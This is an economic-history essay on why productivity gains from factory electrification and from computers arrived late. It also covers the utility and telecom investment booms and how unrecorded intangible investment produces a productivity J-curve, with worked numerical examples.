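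David and Wright also find that the acceleration was broad, appearing in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries. They borrow the economist Arnold Harberger's distinction between growth like yeast, which makes the whole loaf rise, and growth like mushrooms, which pop up in scattered places for unrelated reasons. Growth in the 1920s looks like yeast, which suggests a cause common to factories of all kinds.

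Other changes also raised factory productivity in the 1920s. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers. Ford's assembly line spread in the same years. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reviews growth accounting studies, which attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth in manufacturing total factor productivity to electrification. That is a large share for one technology, though it means at least half of the growth had other causes.

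### Why owners waited

David and Wright think electrification was slow before the 1920s mainly because most owners already had factories that worked. An owner who has paid for a steam-powered plant compares its running costs with the full cost of a new one. Suppose the old plant produces an item for $90 in running costs, while a new electric plant could produce it for $75 plus $20 to pay off the building and machines. The owner keeps the old plant, because $90 is less than $95. Someone building a first factory would have to pay the $20 either way, so they would choose electricity at $95 over steam at $110. Electrification therefore spread as fast as companies built new factories, and in the 1920s they built many.

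Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in much of the country. In many markets it could hardly compete with established steam on energy costs, according to *How They Won the Market*, on the engineering history site ETHW. In 1909, factories generated their own electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity, which meant buying generators as well as motors. By 1919, utilities supplied the electricity for 57 percent of it. This shift was possible because alternating current could travel long distances cheaply and steam turbines generated power at a much lower cost in large stations than in small ones. State regulation also helped by freeing utilities from town governments and letting them build regional networks. The real price of utility power fell substantially after about 1914 to 1917.

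Even with cheap power, the gains depended on engineers who knew how to use it and machines that suited it. Toolmakers had always built machines with pulleys for belts. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30 percent of their products to separate motors, and one engineer complained that machine tools needed a complete redesign. Alternating-current motors were cheap and simple, but their speed was hard to vary. Detroit Edison tried to make up for its customers' lack of expertise by lending them motors and, from 1905, giving them free engineering help. As late as 1926 a General Electric engineer wrote that it was difficult to choose between group and unit drive without knowing all the operating conditions.

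Redesigning a factory's layout saved more money as wages rose. Damron cites a 1934 estimate that moving materials took more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill, so a layout that halved this work would have saved over 10 percent of wages. Official statistics did not record the cost of redesign as investment, which may have held down measured productivity while factories were being redesigned.

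### Faster gains near cheap power

If rebuilding was the main obstacle, cheap electricity should have taken a long time to raise productivity even where it was available. Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Powering Up Productivity*, using American census data on industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so a factory's location determined its access. Hydroelectric plants supplied the cheapest power, and the benefit seems to have reached factories up to about 70 kilometers away.

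They compared industries that had used a lot of power before electrification, such as iron and steel, with industries that had used little. If cheap electricity raised productivity, the power-intensive industries should have outgrown the others in productivity by more in counties near a hydroelectric plant than in counties far from one. This design rules out explanations that apply to a whole county, such as a good harbor, or to a whole industry, such as a new way of making steel.

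By 1900, nearby hydropower had raised output per worker about 4 percent more in industries at the 75th percentile of power use than in those at the 25th. By 1920 the difference was about 11 percent, and it stayed there until 1940. Within about ten years, factories near hydropower also had more capital per worker, a wider variety of occupations and fewer craftsmen.

When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries across the whole country, they found the same long delay as earlier historians, with no gains showing up until 1930. They conclude that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity in many places, and that reorganizing the factory was less of an obstacle than historians had thought.

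The evidence for very early gains has some weaknesses. The main measure of access comes from a 1912 map of power plants, so some counties counted as having hydropower in 1900 may not have had a plant yet. A shorter list of the 44 plants that existed in 1900 gives noisier results, with clear gains only by 1920, although it is less precise about where the plants were. Output per worker, which is measured in dollars, also rises when firms charge higher prices or workers have more equipment. The method estimates how much one group of industries gained relative to another, so the effect on the whole country is unknown.

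Damron followed individual cotton mills in North Carolina, where the share using electricity rose from 5 percent in 1905 to 83 percent in 1926. He compared each mill before and after the switch and found that electrification raised output and productivity. More machinery, more energy, night shifts and better products explain little of the gain in output per worker. This fits the idea that reorganization produced the gains, though he could not observe how the mills were laid out.

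He also finds support for several explanations of the delay. Factories with steam engines were more likely to electrify than factories with water wheels, whose owners had already paid for dams and had no coal costs to cut. Corporations were more likely to switch than partnerships and individual owners, probably because they could raise money more easily. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were also more likely to switch.

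These studies are consistent with both explanations. Electricity seems to have raised productivity through factory redesign, while the price of power determined when most owners found a redesign worth paying for. Many of them then reorganized within about a decade.

### How long was the lag?

The surge may also have started earlier than the 1920s. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, separated the long-run trend in American manufacturing from the business cycle. Labor productivity grew 1.3 percent a year from 1889 to 1906 and 2.2 percent a year from 1906 to 1929. They date the acceleration to 1906–1924, after which growth stayed at the higher rate, and they attribute part of the rapid growth of the 1920s to the business cycle. By their estimate, the lasting increase was about 1 percentage point a year, well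 below what a simple comparison of decades suggests.

The length of the lag then depends on which start and which result a historian picks:

| Starting point | To the first gains near hydropower (1900) | To the change in trend (1906) | To the 1920s surge (1919) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edison sells power in New York (1882) | 18 years | 24 years | 37 years |
| Niagara Falls hydropower opens (1895) | 5 years | 11 years | 24 years |
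| Large turbines dominate and utility power is cheap (1917) | – | – | 2 years |

Only one of these lags is close to forty years, and it is counted from 1882, when electricity could not yet do what factories used it for in the 1920s. Before 1885 most motors had less than one horsepower, and Edison's direct current could not travel far economically. Counting from 1882 therefore includes the time inventors took to make electricity good and cheap as well as the time factories took to adopt it. Jovanovic and Rousseau get a lag of about twenty years because they start in 1894, which leaves out much of the time inventors needed. Anyone who uses electricity to forecast the effects of AI also has to choose whether to count the years spent improving the technology.

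Britain's experience suggests that countries that adopt a technology later can wait less time for the productivity gains. Britain's power industry stayed small and local until Parliament set up a national board in 1926, and the country built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Labor productivity in British manufacturing grew 1.7 percent a year from 1924 to 1929 and 2.5 percent a year from 1929 to 1937. By the end of the 1930s, British factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. David and Wright argue that Britain caught up quickly because its firms could copy a technology that Americans had already learned to use.

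Japan's record is less clear. David and Wright cite estimates that total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew fastest in the 1920s, at 4.3 percent a year, as small workshops replaced hand tools with machines driven by small motors. Ristuccia and Solomou estimate that Japanese labor productivity grew only 0.4 percent a year from 1916 to 1927 and accelerated only afterward. Germany's productivity growth did not exceed that of its best prewar decades, possibly because the war had done so much damage. The general pattern supports a link between electricity and productivity, but the timing in each country also depended on wars, wages and exchange rates.

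### The electric utility boom

Investors were excited about electricity long before it changed factories. British electrical companies raised unusually large sums between 1880 and 1882, and their share prices collapsed late in 1882. British manufacturing did not speed up until more than forty years later.

The American boom in utility shares came late in the process, in the 1920s, when factories were making their largest productivity gains. Samuel Insull, president of Commonwealth Edison in Chicago, showed that merging small utilities into one large system could give big power stations enough customers to bring down costs. Holding companies, which own controlling stakes in other companies, raised much of the money for regional networks.

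They also borrowed to buy companies that were already in debt. Suppose a power company earns $6 million a year before interest and owes $2.5 million in interest, which leaves $3.5 million for its shareholders. A holding company buys all its shares, mostly with borrowed money, and owes $2.4 million a year in interest of its own, so it keeps $1.1 million. If the power company's earnings fall by a quarter, to $4.5 million, it is still profitable, but only $2 million is left for the holding company, which can no longer pay its own lenders.

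American shares rose along with productivity in the 1920s and then crashed in 1929, as Dominic Wilson and Vickie Chang, analysts at Goldman Sachs, describe in comparing the decade with the AI boom. Insull's holding companies failed in 1932, and Congress restricted utility holding companies in 1935. The power stations and redesigned factories remained, and manufacturing output per hour was 17 percent higher in 1937 than in 1929, despite the Depression. As with the railways, investors lost money on a system that customers went on using, but with electricity the largest productivity gains came before the crash.

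### The dynamo and the computer

The economic historian Paul David made electrification a standard comparison for new technologies in his 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is a generator). Economists were puzzled that computers were everywhere but productivity growth was slow. David pointed out that electricity had barely begun to matter in 1900, about as long after Edison's first power stations as 1990 was after Intel's first microprocessor. Only 3 percent of American homes had electric light at the turn of the century, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, from the newsletter Faster, Please. On this view, computers in 1990 were at a stage like that of electricity when factories used it to turn their old line shafts.

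In their later essay, David and Wright developed the comparison between electrification and computers. Many offices first used personal computers as terminals for their existing mainframes, much as factories added motors to existing shafts. Staff produced better-looking documents and more reports, but hardly changed how they organized their work. More recently, Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite electrification as an example of how a technology's capability, its commercial scale and its effect on jobs arrive at different times.

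But David and Wright warned that two similar curves may be a coincidence. They thought the history justified telling people in the 1990s that it was too early to be disappointed in computers. The history could not show that a productivity surge would follow, or how quickly computers would spread, because both depended on decisions that companies and governments had yet to make.

Jovanovic and Rousseau found that electricity spread faster than computers, although the price of computing fell much more quickly. If price were the only thing holding a technology back, computers should have spread faster. Cheap power seems to explain much of the timing of the change in American factories between 1900 and 1930, but falling prices explain the spread of computers less easily.

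## How did computers and the internet show up in the economy?

Growth in American output per hour roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, about five years after Paul David published his comparison of computers with the dynamo. It averaged about 3 percent a year from 1995 to 2004, then fell back to about 1.5 percent. Halfway through the years of faster growth, many of the companies that had laid the internet's cables went bankrupt.

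### The Solow paradox

The economist Robert Solow stated the puzzle in a 1987 newspaper article, *We'd better watch out*: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Output per hour in American business (leaving out farms) grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973. From 1974 to 1995 it grew only 1.56 percent a year, according to Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013), in *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*

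Triplett (1999), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, reviewed economists' explanations for the paradox. One was that computers were not everywhere. Between 1980 and 1992 they made up less than 1 percent of the value of all inputs, so even very fast growth in computing power added little to output. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 1994 that computers contributed about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.3 percent annual growth in output. Steam also made little difference to British growth before 1830 because it was a small share of inputs.

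*A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) describes other economists who were more pessimistic. In 1993, Paul Krugman doubted that the gains were merely late and worried that productivity growth might fall further. In 1998, Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued that the problem was computers themselves. He thought they did little for many service industries, that each increase in speed and memory was worth less than the last, and that much of what people did on them produced nothing.

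Later data showed that information technology (IT) had contributed more to growth than it first appeared to. In 1999 the US government began to count software as investment. Including software, communications equipment and chipmaking, Byrne and colleagues estimate that IT added 0.77 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1974 and 1995. That is half of all productivity growth in those years and twice Crafts's estimate of steam's peak contribution in Britain, although the two estimates use very different data. Solow was right that overall productivity growth was slow, but this was mostly because businesses outside IT were barely becoming more efficient.

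Large revisions eventually revealed the acceleration. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth in 1996 at 0.8 percent. A year later it had raised the figure to 1.9 percent, partly because a new survey showed that people had worked fewer hours than the bureau had assumed. By 2007 the estimate was 2.7 percent.

### What the surge consisted of

Economists who study the surge use growth accounting but separate IT from other kinds of capital. From 1995 to 2000, IT capital accounted for roughly 6 percent of income, and firms' purchases raised IT capital per hour worked by roughly 18 percent a year. This growth added 0.06 × 18, or about 1.1 points a year, to labor productivity growth.

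The companies that make IT also become more productive. Economists estimate this from prices. If the price of a chip halves while wages and materials cost the same, chipmakers must be using far fewer inputs per chip. An industry whose sales equal 1 percent of business output, and whose total factor productivity grows 30 percent a year, adds 0.3 percentage points to national growth. This method overstates productivity growth when companies cut prices by accepting lower profit margins, and chipmakers' margins did narrow between 1995 and 2001.

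The growth that remains after accounting for other equipment and a more skilled workforce is total factor productivity growth in the rest of business, which combines any gains from using computers well with unrelated improvements. Byrne and colleagues' estimates, in percentage points a year, are as follows.

| | 1974–95 | 1995–2004 | 2004–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying IT | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Making IT | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
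| Total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other equipment and buildings | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| More skilled workforce | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Adjustments for the business cycle and installation costs | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| **Labor productivity growth** | **1.56** | **3.06** | **1.56** |

Growth sped up by 1.5 percentage points after 1995. Buying and making IT account for about half of that increase, and faster total factor productivity growth in the rest of business accounts for the other half.

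Studies whose data end earlier attribute more of the acceleration to IT. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) attributes about two-thirds of the acceleration during the 1990s to it. Jorgenson and colleagues put IT's share at almost 80 percent when they compare 1995–2000 with 1973–95, but at only 24 percent when they compare 2000–05 with the same earlier period. IT's contribution was largest before 2000, and most of the improvement elsewhere came afterward.

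### Shops and warehouses

Many of the gains outside the IT industry came from wholesale and retail trade. In *Explaining a Productive Decade*, Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007) find that growth in wholesale output per hour rose from 2.2 percent a year in 1988–95 to 5.4 percent in 1995–2000, while growth in retail output per hour rose from 2.7 to 4.7 percent. The two sectors produced about 14 percent of private output, so they account for roughly 0.4 percentage points of the increase of about 1 point in productivity growth across all private industry.

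McKinsey Global Institute's *US productivity growth, 1995–2000* attributes most of the acceleration in productivity in general merchandise retail to Wal-Mart, either directly or through the pressure it put on rivals. Wal-Mart had very large shops, low everyday prices and an efficient system for moving goods. According to McKinsey Quarterly, productivity growth in general merchandise more than tripled after 1995 as competitors copied these practices faster, with some contribution from strong demand and shoppers choosing more expensive goods.

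It is hard to say how much of the productivity acceleration was due to computers. Fernald and Ramnath (2004) find that most of the acceleration in total factor productivity happened outside the industries that make IT. They describe retailers reorganizing stores and whole companies, often in ways that depended on IT. If a retailer tracks its stock by computer and uses the data to redesign its deliveries, the gain depends on both the computer and the redesign, so there is no obvious way to divide it between them.

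Oliner and colleagues looked for a link between computers and productivity across 60 industries. Four of these made IT. They classed 26 others, where IT earned a larger than typical share of capital income, as heavy users and the remaining 30 as light users. The heavy users' contribution to national productivity growth rose from 0.48 percentage points a year in 1988–95 to 1.31 in 1995–2000, while the light users' contribution fell from 0.74 to 0.41. One would expect this pattern if computers were behind much of the surge, but industries that were about to grow quickly may also have bought more computers.

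The surge was less widespread than the one in factories during the 1920s. The McKinsey Global Institute found that 6 of 59 sectors accounted for virtually all net productivity growth between 1995 and 1999. That count understates how widespread the gains were, because losses in some sectors offset gains in others. Oliner and colleagues found that productivity growth increased in 8 of 15 broad sectors, and that those 8 produced 73 percent of private output.

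### Rising productivity after the crash

Productivity growth rose after 2000 even though IT investment fell sharply and many analysts expected a slowdown. Oliner and colleagues estimate that it averaged 2.5 percent a year in 1995–2000 and 2.9 percent in 2000–06. IT's direct contribution fell from 1.8 to 1.1 percentage points, but total factor productivity growth in the rest of business more than offset this, rising from about 0.4 to 1.2 points.

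The productivity gains after 2000 may have been a delayed return on the computers firms bought in the 1990s, because firms needed a few years to reorganize around them. Gordon instead emphasized that companies cut costs after profits collapsed, getting more output from fewer people. Total hours worked in the private economy had been growing 2 percent a year, but fell slightly between 2000 and 2005.

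Oliner and colleagues found some support for Gordon's explanation. The industries whose profits fell most between the late 1990s and 2001 tended to have the largest productivity gains in the early 2000s. In the 1990s, productivity growth had sped up more in the industries that relied most on IT, but this link disappeared after 2000. Gains from cutting jobs would not continue, because a company can cut the same job only once. Part of the apparent acceleration after 2000 may also be a measurement error. When Oliner and colleagues counted the intangible capital that firms build alongside software, productivity growth after 2000 was slower than in the late 1990s.

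The test is weaker evidence against delayed gains from computers, because firms may have taken different lengths of time to reorganize, and the industries that had invested most may already have made their gains by 2000.

### Why the surge ended

Productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, before the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have started the slowdown. In 2004–12, IT's direct contribution to productivity growth was slightly smaller than before 1995, and total factor productivity outside IT barely grew.

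Gordon had predicted something like this. He attributed the late-1990s gains partly to one-time events, such as the invention of the internet and the rush to replace computers that might fail in the year 2000. He later argued that the IT revolution was mostly over and had raised productivity growth for only about a decade.

Byrne and colleagues agree that the boost was gone by 2004, but they think the technology kept improving. From 1993 to 2012 the chip industry took about two years to shrink the smallest features on a chip by 30 percent, instead of the three years it had taken previously. In tests, the performance of Intel's processors rose about 30 percent a year between 2001 and 2012. Progress seemed to have stalled because the official price index barely fell in 2012, but a new index based on the prices of chips at their launch fell 36 percent a year from 2006 to 2011. Some of the missing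 contribution had moved overseas. The share of American business output made up of computers, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70 percent from 2000 to 2012.

Faster chips did not keep productivity growth high, probably because many of the gains came from companies reorganizing, and a retailer that adopts Wal-Mart's methods gains from them only once. Between 2004 and 2012, new uses of computers did not raise national productivity fast enough to replace the gains from earlier uses.

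In 2013 Byrne and colleagues thought a second wave of productivity growth from IT was possible. Their central projection was 1.8 percent growth a year, with 2.5 percent in a more optimistic case where faster progress in IT spread to other industries. Syverson writes in an essay for the Economic Innovation Group that growth in the 2010s was about 1.5 percent, close to Gordon's forecast.

Forecasters also missed the start of the surge. In January 1997, after five years of reported productivity growth of 1.0 percent a year, the Congressional Budget Office projected 1.2 percent a year for the next decade. In January 2001, after five years at a reported 2.8 percent, it projected 2.7 percent. Byrne and colleagues collected forecasts from 2007 that averaged 2.3 percent, but growth from 2004 to 2012 was 1.56 percent. Forecasters mostly assumed that the recent past would continue, so they did badly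 when the trend changed.

### The telecom boom

While retailers were buying computers, telecommunications companies were building the networks to connect them. The publicly traded ones raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to the World Bank (2026). Much of the money went into fiber-optic cable.

Companies based their plans on a belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, the historian of the Railway Mania, was a researcher at Bell Labs at the time. He found that traffic was doubling about once a year for most of the 1990s boom, according to *Big tech spending on AI data centers and infrastructure* (2025) from IEEE ComSoc, a society of communications engineers. Over three years, traffic grows 8-fold if it doubles every year and almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every 100 days.

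Growth of 100 percent a year was still extraordinary, but a company planning for it would have needed far less cable. Executives and banks had reasons not to check the forecast, since everyone involved would profit while the boom lasted. Level 3, a new company building a fiber network, was spending about $110 million a week. Its co-founder Kevin O'Hara recalled "an absolute gold rush" in which investors threw money at the company.

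Only 2.7 percent of the fiber was in use in 2002, according to the World Bank. This figure overstates the waste, because companies buried spare fiber on purpose, since most of the cost of a cable route is digging the trench. Even so, they had built far more capacity than customers would pay for. The industry owed about $1 trillion by the time of the crash. Twenty-three companies could not pay their lenders and went bankrupt, as American railroads had in 1873. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history up to then. Level 3 survived, but its shares lost 95 percent of their value.

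Much of the fiber then lay unused for more than a decade. IEEE ComSoc credits video streaming and other new uses with absorbing much of the surplus in the early 2010s. Level 3's executives had correctly expected streaming to fill the network, but they were about ten years too early, and the company could not wait that long because it had interest to pay.

Internet firms that used the network eventually did much better than the companies that built it, but they also took years to earn much. Amazon sold its first book online in 1995, reported its first full-year profit for 2003, and did not reach $10 billion in annual profit until 2018. By 2025 Google's search engine was bringing in about $54 billion in advertising revenue each quarter.

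Investors who held shares across the whole American stock market had a milder experience. Goldman Sachs analysts find that shares made healthy but unspectacular gains between 1996 and 2005, despite the boom and crash, and that company profits grew modestly faster than the economy. The people who lost heavily were mainly those who bought near the peak or invested in companies that failed.

### How this boom differed from earlier ones

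Use of the internet grew much faster than profits from it. Traffic that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, but the companies carrying it could not cover their debts. The Erie Canal had gained customers and revenue at the same time, while British railways' revenue had grown more slowly than their track. In each case, investors' returns depended on how much companies had built relative to what customers would pay, so the number of users alone would not have predicted them.

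Computers also raised productivity more than steam did, but for a shorter time. American output per hour grew an extra 1.5 points a year for nine years, which left it about 14 percent above its earlier path, and then the extra growth stopped. Steam's smaller contribution in Britain lasted about eighty years. Electricity falls between the two on Ristuccia and Solomou's estimates.

The wait before the surge depends on the starting point, as it does for electricity. The surge came 24 years after Intel's first microprocessor in 1971, but only about 15 years after the personal computers of the early 1980s. It began just as the public started to go online, which suggests that the first gains came mostly from computers that firms already had and from the rapid fall in chip prices.

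Productivity grew quickly both before and after the crash of 2000. In earlier booms, the largest gains came after the railway crash in Britain and before the crash that ended the electricity boom in America.

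## How does unrecorded investment distort productivity figures?

When employees spend time retraining or redesigning their work, statisticians count the hours but usually not the resulting improvement in the firm's organization. Official productivity is therefore too low while firms reorganize around a new technology. Later, it grows faster than true productivity because firms are using an asset that the statistics omit. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) estimates that by the end of 2017, the true level of American total factor productivity was 15.9 percent above the official one. This estimate covers only the unrecorded investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

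The productivity J-curve gets its name from a chart of the gap between official and true productivity growth, which dips and then climbs roughly like a letter J. The economist Larry Summers noticed that it resembles an older J-curve from international trade, in which a country's trade balance first worsens and then improves after its currency falls.

If the J-curve is real, part of the delay before each past surge may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Some of the jump in American factory productivity in the 1920s, for example, could be earlier progress that showed up late in the figures.

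### What counts as investment

Intangible capital consists of lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software, trained staff and redesigned ways of working. Economists had long studied parts of it, especially research, but most current estimates follow the approach of Corrado, Hulten and Sichel (2005) in *Measuring Capital and Technology*. They argued that spending counts as investment if it gives up consumption now to allow more later. By this test, a company invests when it trains warehouse staff as well as when it builds the warehouse.

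Accountants instead treat training as a running cost, like electricity, that a firm uses up within the year. One reason is that a firm that trains its own staff does not buy the result on a market, so there is no price to record. Also, nobody can inspect the training afterward to see how much is left, and a rival may hire the staff away. In a second paper, *Intangible Capital and Economic Growth* (2006), Corrado, Hulten and Sichel reply that these problems make intangible capital hard to measure but don't make it a running cost. Firms also construct some of their own buildings without a market price, and economists still count those as capital.

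The table shows their estimates of what American businesses spent on each kind of intangible in 1998–2000, and which kinds are included in national accounts (the official statistics behind GDP).

| Kind of spending | Billions of dollars a year | In US accounts then? | Under current international rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and databases | 155 | Almost all | Yes |
| Scientific research and development | 184 | No | Yes |
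| Other product development, design, entertainment and mineral exploration | 241 | Small parts | Partly |
| Advertising and market research | 236 | No | No |
| Training | 116 | No | No |
| Organizational change | 291 | No | No |
| **Total** | **1,220** | | |

The total was about 13 percent of GDP. The benefits of some of this spending, such as advertising for this week's sale, don't last long enough for it to count as investment, so Corrado and colleagues counted only about 60 percent of advertising. After such exclusions, investment came to about $1 trillion in 1999, roughly as much as businesses invested in buildings and machines.

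The figure for organizational change, which matters most for the J-curve, is the least certain. It combines $81 billion in management consultants' revenue with $210 billion for the time executives spent improving their own firms. Corrado and colleagues thought the second number could be anywhere from $105 billion to $345 billion.

Statisticians now count more kinds of spending as investment. An article from BBVA OpenMind describes how the 2008 international accounting rules added research and development. Training and the redesign of work are still not recorded as investment.

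Unrecorded investment by American businesses had reached as much as $800 billion a year by 2003, according to Corrado and colleagues. Counting it would have raised measured business output by 12 percent in 2000–2003, compared with about 5 percent fifty years earlier. It would also have raised measured profits, because firms subtract spending such as training from revenue, and treating that spending as investment adds it back. All of the extra income belongs to the firms' owners, so labor's share of business income falls from about 70 percent to 60 percent.

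### A firm that reorganizes

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year. It buys a new technology and moves 10 workers off production for two years to redesign how everyone works. During those two years, the other 90 workers make 90 units a year. After the redesign, the 10 workers return to production, and all 100 together make 120 units a year.

Official output per worker falls from 1.00 to 0.90 and then jumps to 1.20, a rise of a third from its low. Finding the true figure requires correcting both output and inputs. The 10 workers' redesign work is also output, and it can be valued at the goods they would otherwise have made, 10 units a year. Total output therefore stayed at 100 during the redesign, and after two years the firm owned 20 units of intangible capital.

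The firm then uses that capital, like its machines, to make its 120 units, so the calculation has to include a charge for it. Corrado and colleagues set the yearly charge for any asset equal to the return its owner could earn elsewhere, plus the rate at which the asset wears out, minus any expected rise in its price. With a 5 percent return, 20 percent wear and a steady price, the charge is 25 percent of 20 units, or 5 units a year.

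| | Before | During the redesign | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods made | 100 | 90 | 120 |
| Redesign work | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Charge for intangible capital | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Official output per worker | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

True productivity rises by about 15 percent. The official figures show a slump that did not happen, followed by a recovery more than twice as large as the real gain. Comparing only the first and last years still gives a gain of 20 percent, which is too high because the firm now has an input that nobody counts.

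The answer depends on how long the redesign stays useful. Corrado and colleagues assume that training and organizational change lose 40 percent of their value each year. At that rate the charge would be 45 percent of 20 units, or 9 units, and true productivity would rise by only 11 percent. They averaged their rates for research (20 percent) and brands (60 percent) because very little was known about how quickly a reorganization loses value.

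### When official growth is too low or too high

Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same two corrections for a whole economy by extending growth accounting. Unrecorded investment becomes an additional output, and the stock that it builds up becomes an additional input. In symbols, the usual growth accounting identity gives official total factor productivity growth, g, as:

g = y − l × h − (1 − l) × k

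Here y is growth in recorded output, h is growth in hours worked, k is growth in recorded capital and l is labor's share of income. The corrected version needs four more quantities:

- θ, unrecorded investment as a share of all output, including itself
- i, the growth rate of unrecorded investment
- n, the growth rate of the unrecorded stock
- s, the share of all income that pays for the use of that stock

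Because total income is now larger, labor's share shrinks to (1 − θ) × l. The unrecorded stock receives s, and recorded capital receives the rest. True total factor productivity growth, g*, is then:

g* = (1 − θ) × y + θ × i − (1 − θ) × l × h − [1 − (1 − θ) × l − s] × k − s × n

Substituting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives the error in the official figure:

g − g* = s × (n − k) − θ × (i − k − g)

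The first term raises official productivity growth when the unrecorded stock grows faster than recorded capital, because firms are using more of an input that official statistics don't count. The second term lowers it when firms rapidly increase their unrecorded investment, because the statistics miss that growth in output. Early in a boom, the second term is larger because investment grows quickly from a small base while the stock is still too small to earn much. Once investment levels off, the second term changes sign, and official growth is too high.

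The following numbers are invented to show how large the error could be.

| | Early in the boom | After investment levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded investment as a share of output (θ) | 5% | 8% |
| Share of income paying for the unrecorded stock (s) | 3% | 9% |
| Growth in unrecorded investment (i) | 20% | 0% |
| Growth in the unrecorded stock (n) | 10% | 5% |
| Growth in recorded capital (k) | 3% | 3% |
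| Official total factor productivity growth (g) | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| **True total factor productivity growth (g\*)** | **1.6%** | **1.0%** |

In this example, official growth rises by half while true growth slows. The second column shows what Brynjolfsson calls the "harvest phase". If he is right that the US entered this phase in 2025, that year's 2.7 percent growth overstates how much American firms improved.

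The equation also shows that a large amount of unrecorded investment isn't enough to distort growth much. If unrecorded investment, its stock and recorded capital all grow at the same rate, the error shrinks to θ × g. With the 12 percent that Corrado and colleagues found missing from business output, θ is about 11 percent, and official growth of 1 percent a year would be too high by only 0.1 percentage points, though the level of output would still be badly understated.

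### Estimating hidden assets from share prices

Statisticians don't record most of this investment, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred it from the stock market. Investors pay for everything in a company that they expect to earn money, including its trained staff and way of working.

Suppose two companies are alike except that one has $1 million more software, and investors value that company at $3 million more. A competitor could buy the same software for $1 million, so the software can't be worth much more than that by itself. The other $2 million is presumably the value of the training and reorganization that went with it. Economists estimate the ratio of unrecorded to recorded investment by comparing the market values of many companies with their recorded assets. If the ratio is two to one, as in this example, they assume that every dollar of software investment in the national accounts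 came with two dollars of unrecorded investment, and they add that investment to the growth accounting.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found only small effects for research and development. This fits the equation, since a mature activity whose spending grows about as fast as its stock causes little error. Computer hardware had a larger effect and software the largest, and software's effect was continuing in 2017. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson says the understatement can last well beyond a decade.

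Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, point out that Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried a set of plausible values for the software ratio instead of estimating it directly. The 15.9 percent figure therefore depends partly on an assumption about how much hidden investment comes with each dollar of software.

### Is the United States unusual?

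Bounfour and colleagues estimated the ratios for listed companies in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan from 2006 to 2020. They compared each firm's market value, including its debt, with its buildings, machinery, research, software and organizational capital. They counted about 27 percent of selling and administrative costs as investment in organizational capital. A ratio above 1 means investors value an asset at more than it cost, which the researchers took as a sign of hidden investment.

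American productivity growth appeared heavily understated once unrecorded investment was counted. Correcting for software alone raised it by as much as 1.4 percentage points in a single year, twice the peak of 0.7 points that Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found for the years after 2006. The correction for software, research and organizational capital together reached 1.6 points in 2019. Correcting for research alone never changed the American figure by more than 0.4 points.

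The other four countries showed much smaller errors:

- **Britain:** Software made a difference of less than 0.4 points in most years. Organizational capital produced an actual J-curve, with growth understated by as much as 0.8 points and then overstated after 2018.
- **Germany:** Software also mattered little, although the error began to change after 2018.
- **France and Japan:** The error from software was roughly flat, and organizational capital caused only a small understatement.

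Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms use software that American firms paid to develop, and are more reluctant than American firms to reorganize. If so, the gap in productivity growth between the US and both Europe and Japan is wider than official figures show.

The American estimate, a correction of 1.6 percentage points in 2019, is very large. Official total factor productivity growth in American business averaged only 0.9 percent a year from 2017 to 2024 (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, 2025), so the correction would mean that the statistics missed more growth in 2019 than they typically recorded in a year. Bounfour and colleagues point out that official labor productivity growth has since picked up. Several interpretations, including theirs, would predict this.

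Bounfour and colleagues had no software figures for individual firms, so they estimated each firm's software by multiplying its total assets by the average software share in its industry. Two competitors with equal total assets therefore get the same estimate, even if one invested heavily in software and the other bought none. They also estimated subscription costs in all five countries from a survey of Japanese firms.

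Some estimates of the ratio were below 1, including some for French and Japanese software. Taken literally, this means investors valued the software at less than it cost. Bounfour and colleagues treated these results as anomalies and used the ratio for all five countries combined instead. They report that using a ratio of 1, which means no hidden investment, would not have changed their conclusions.

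### Monopolies and bubbles

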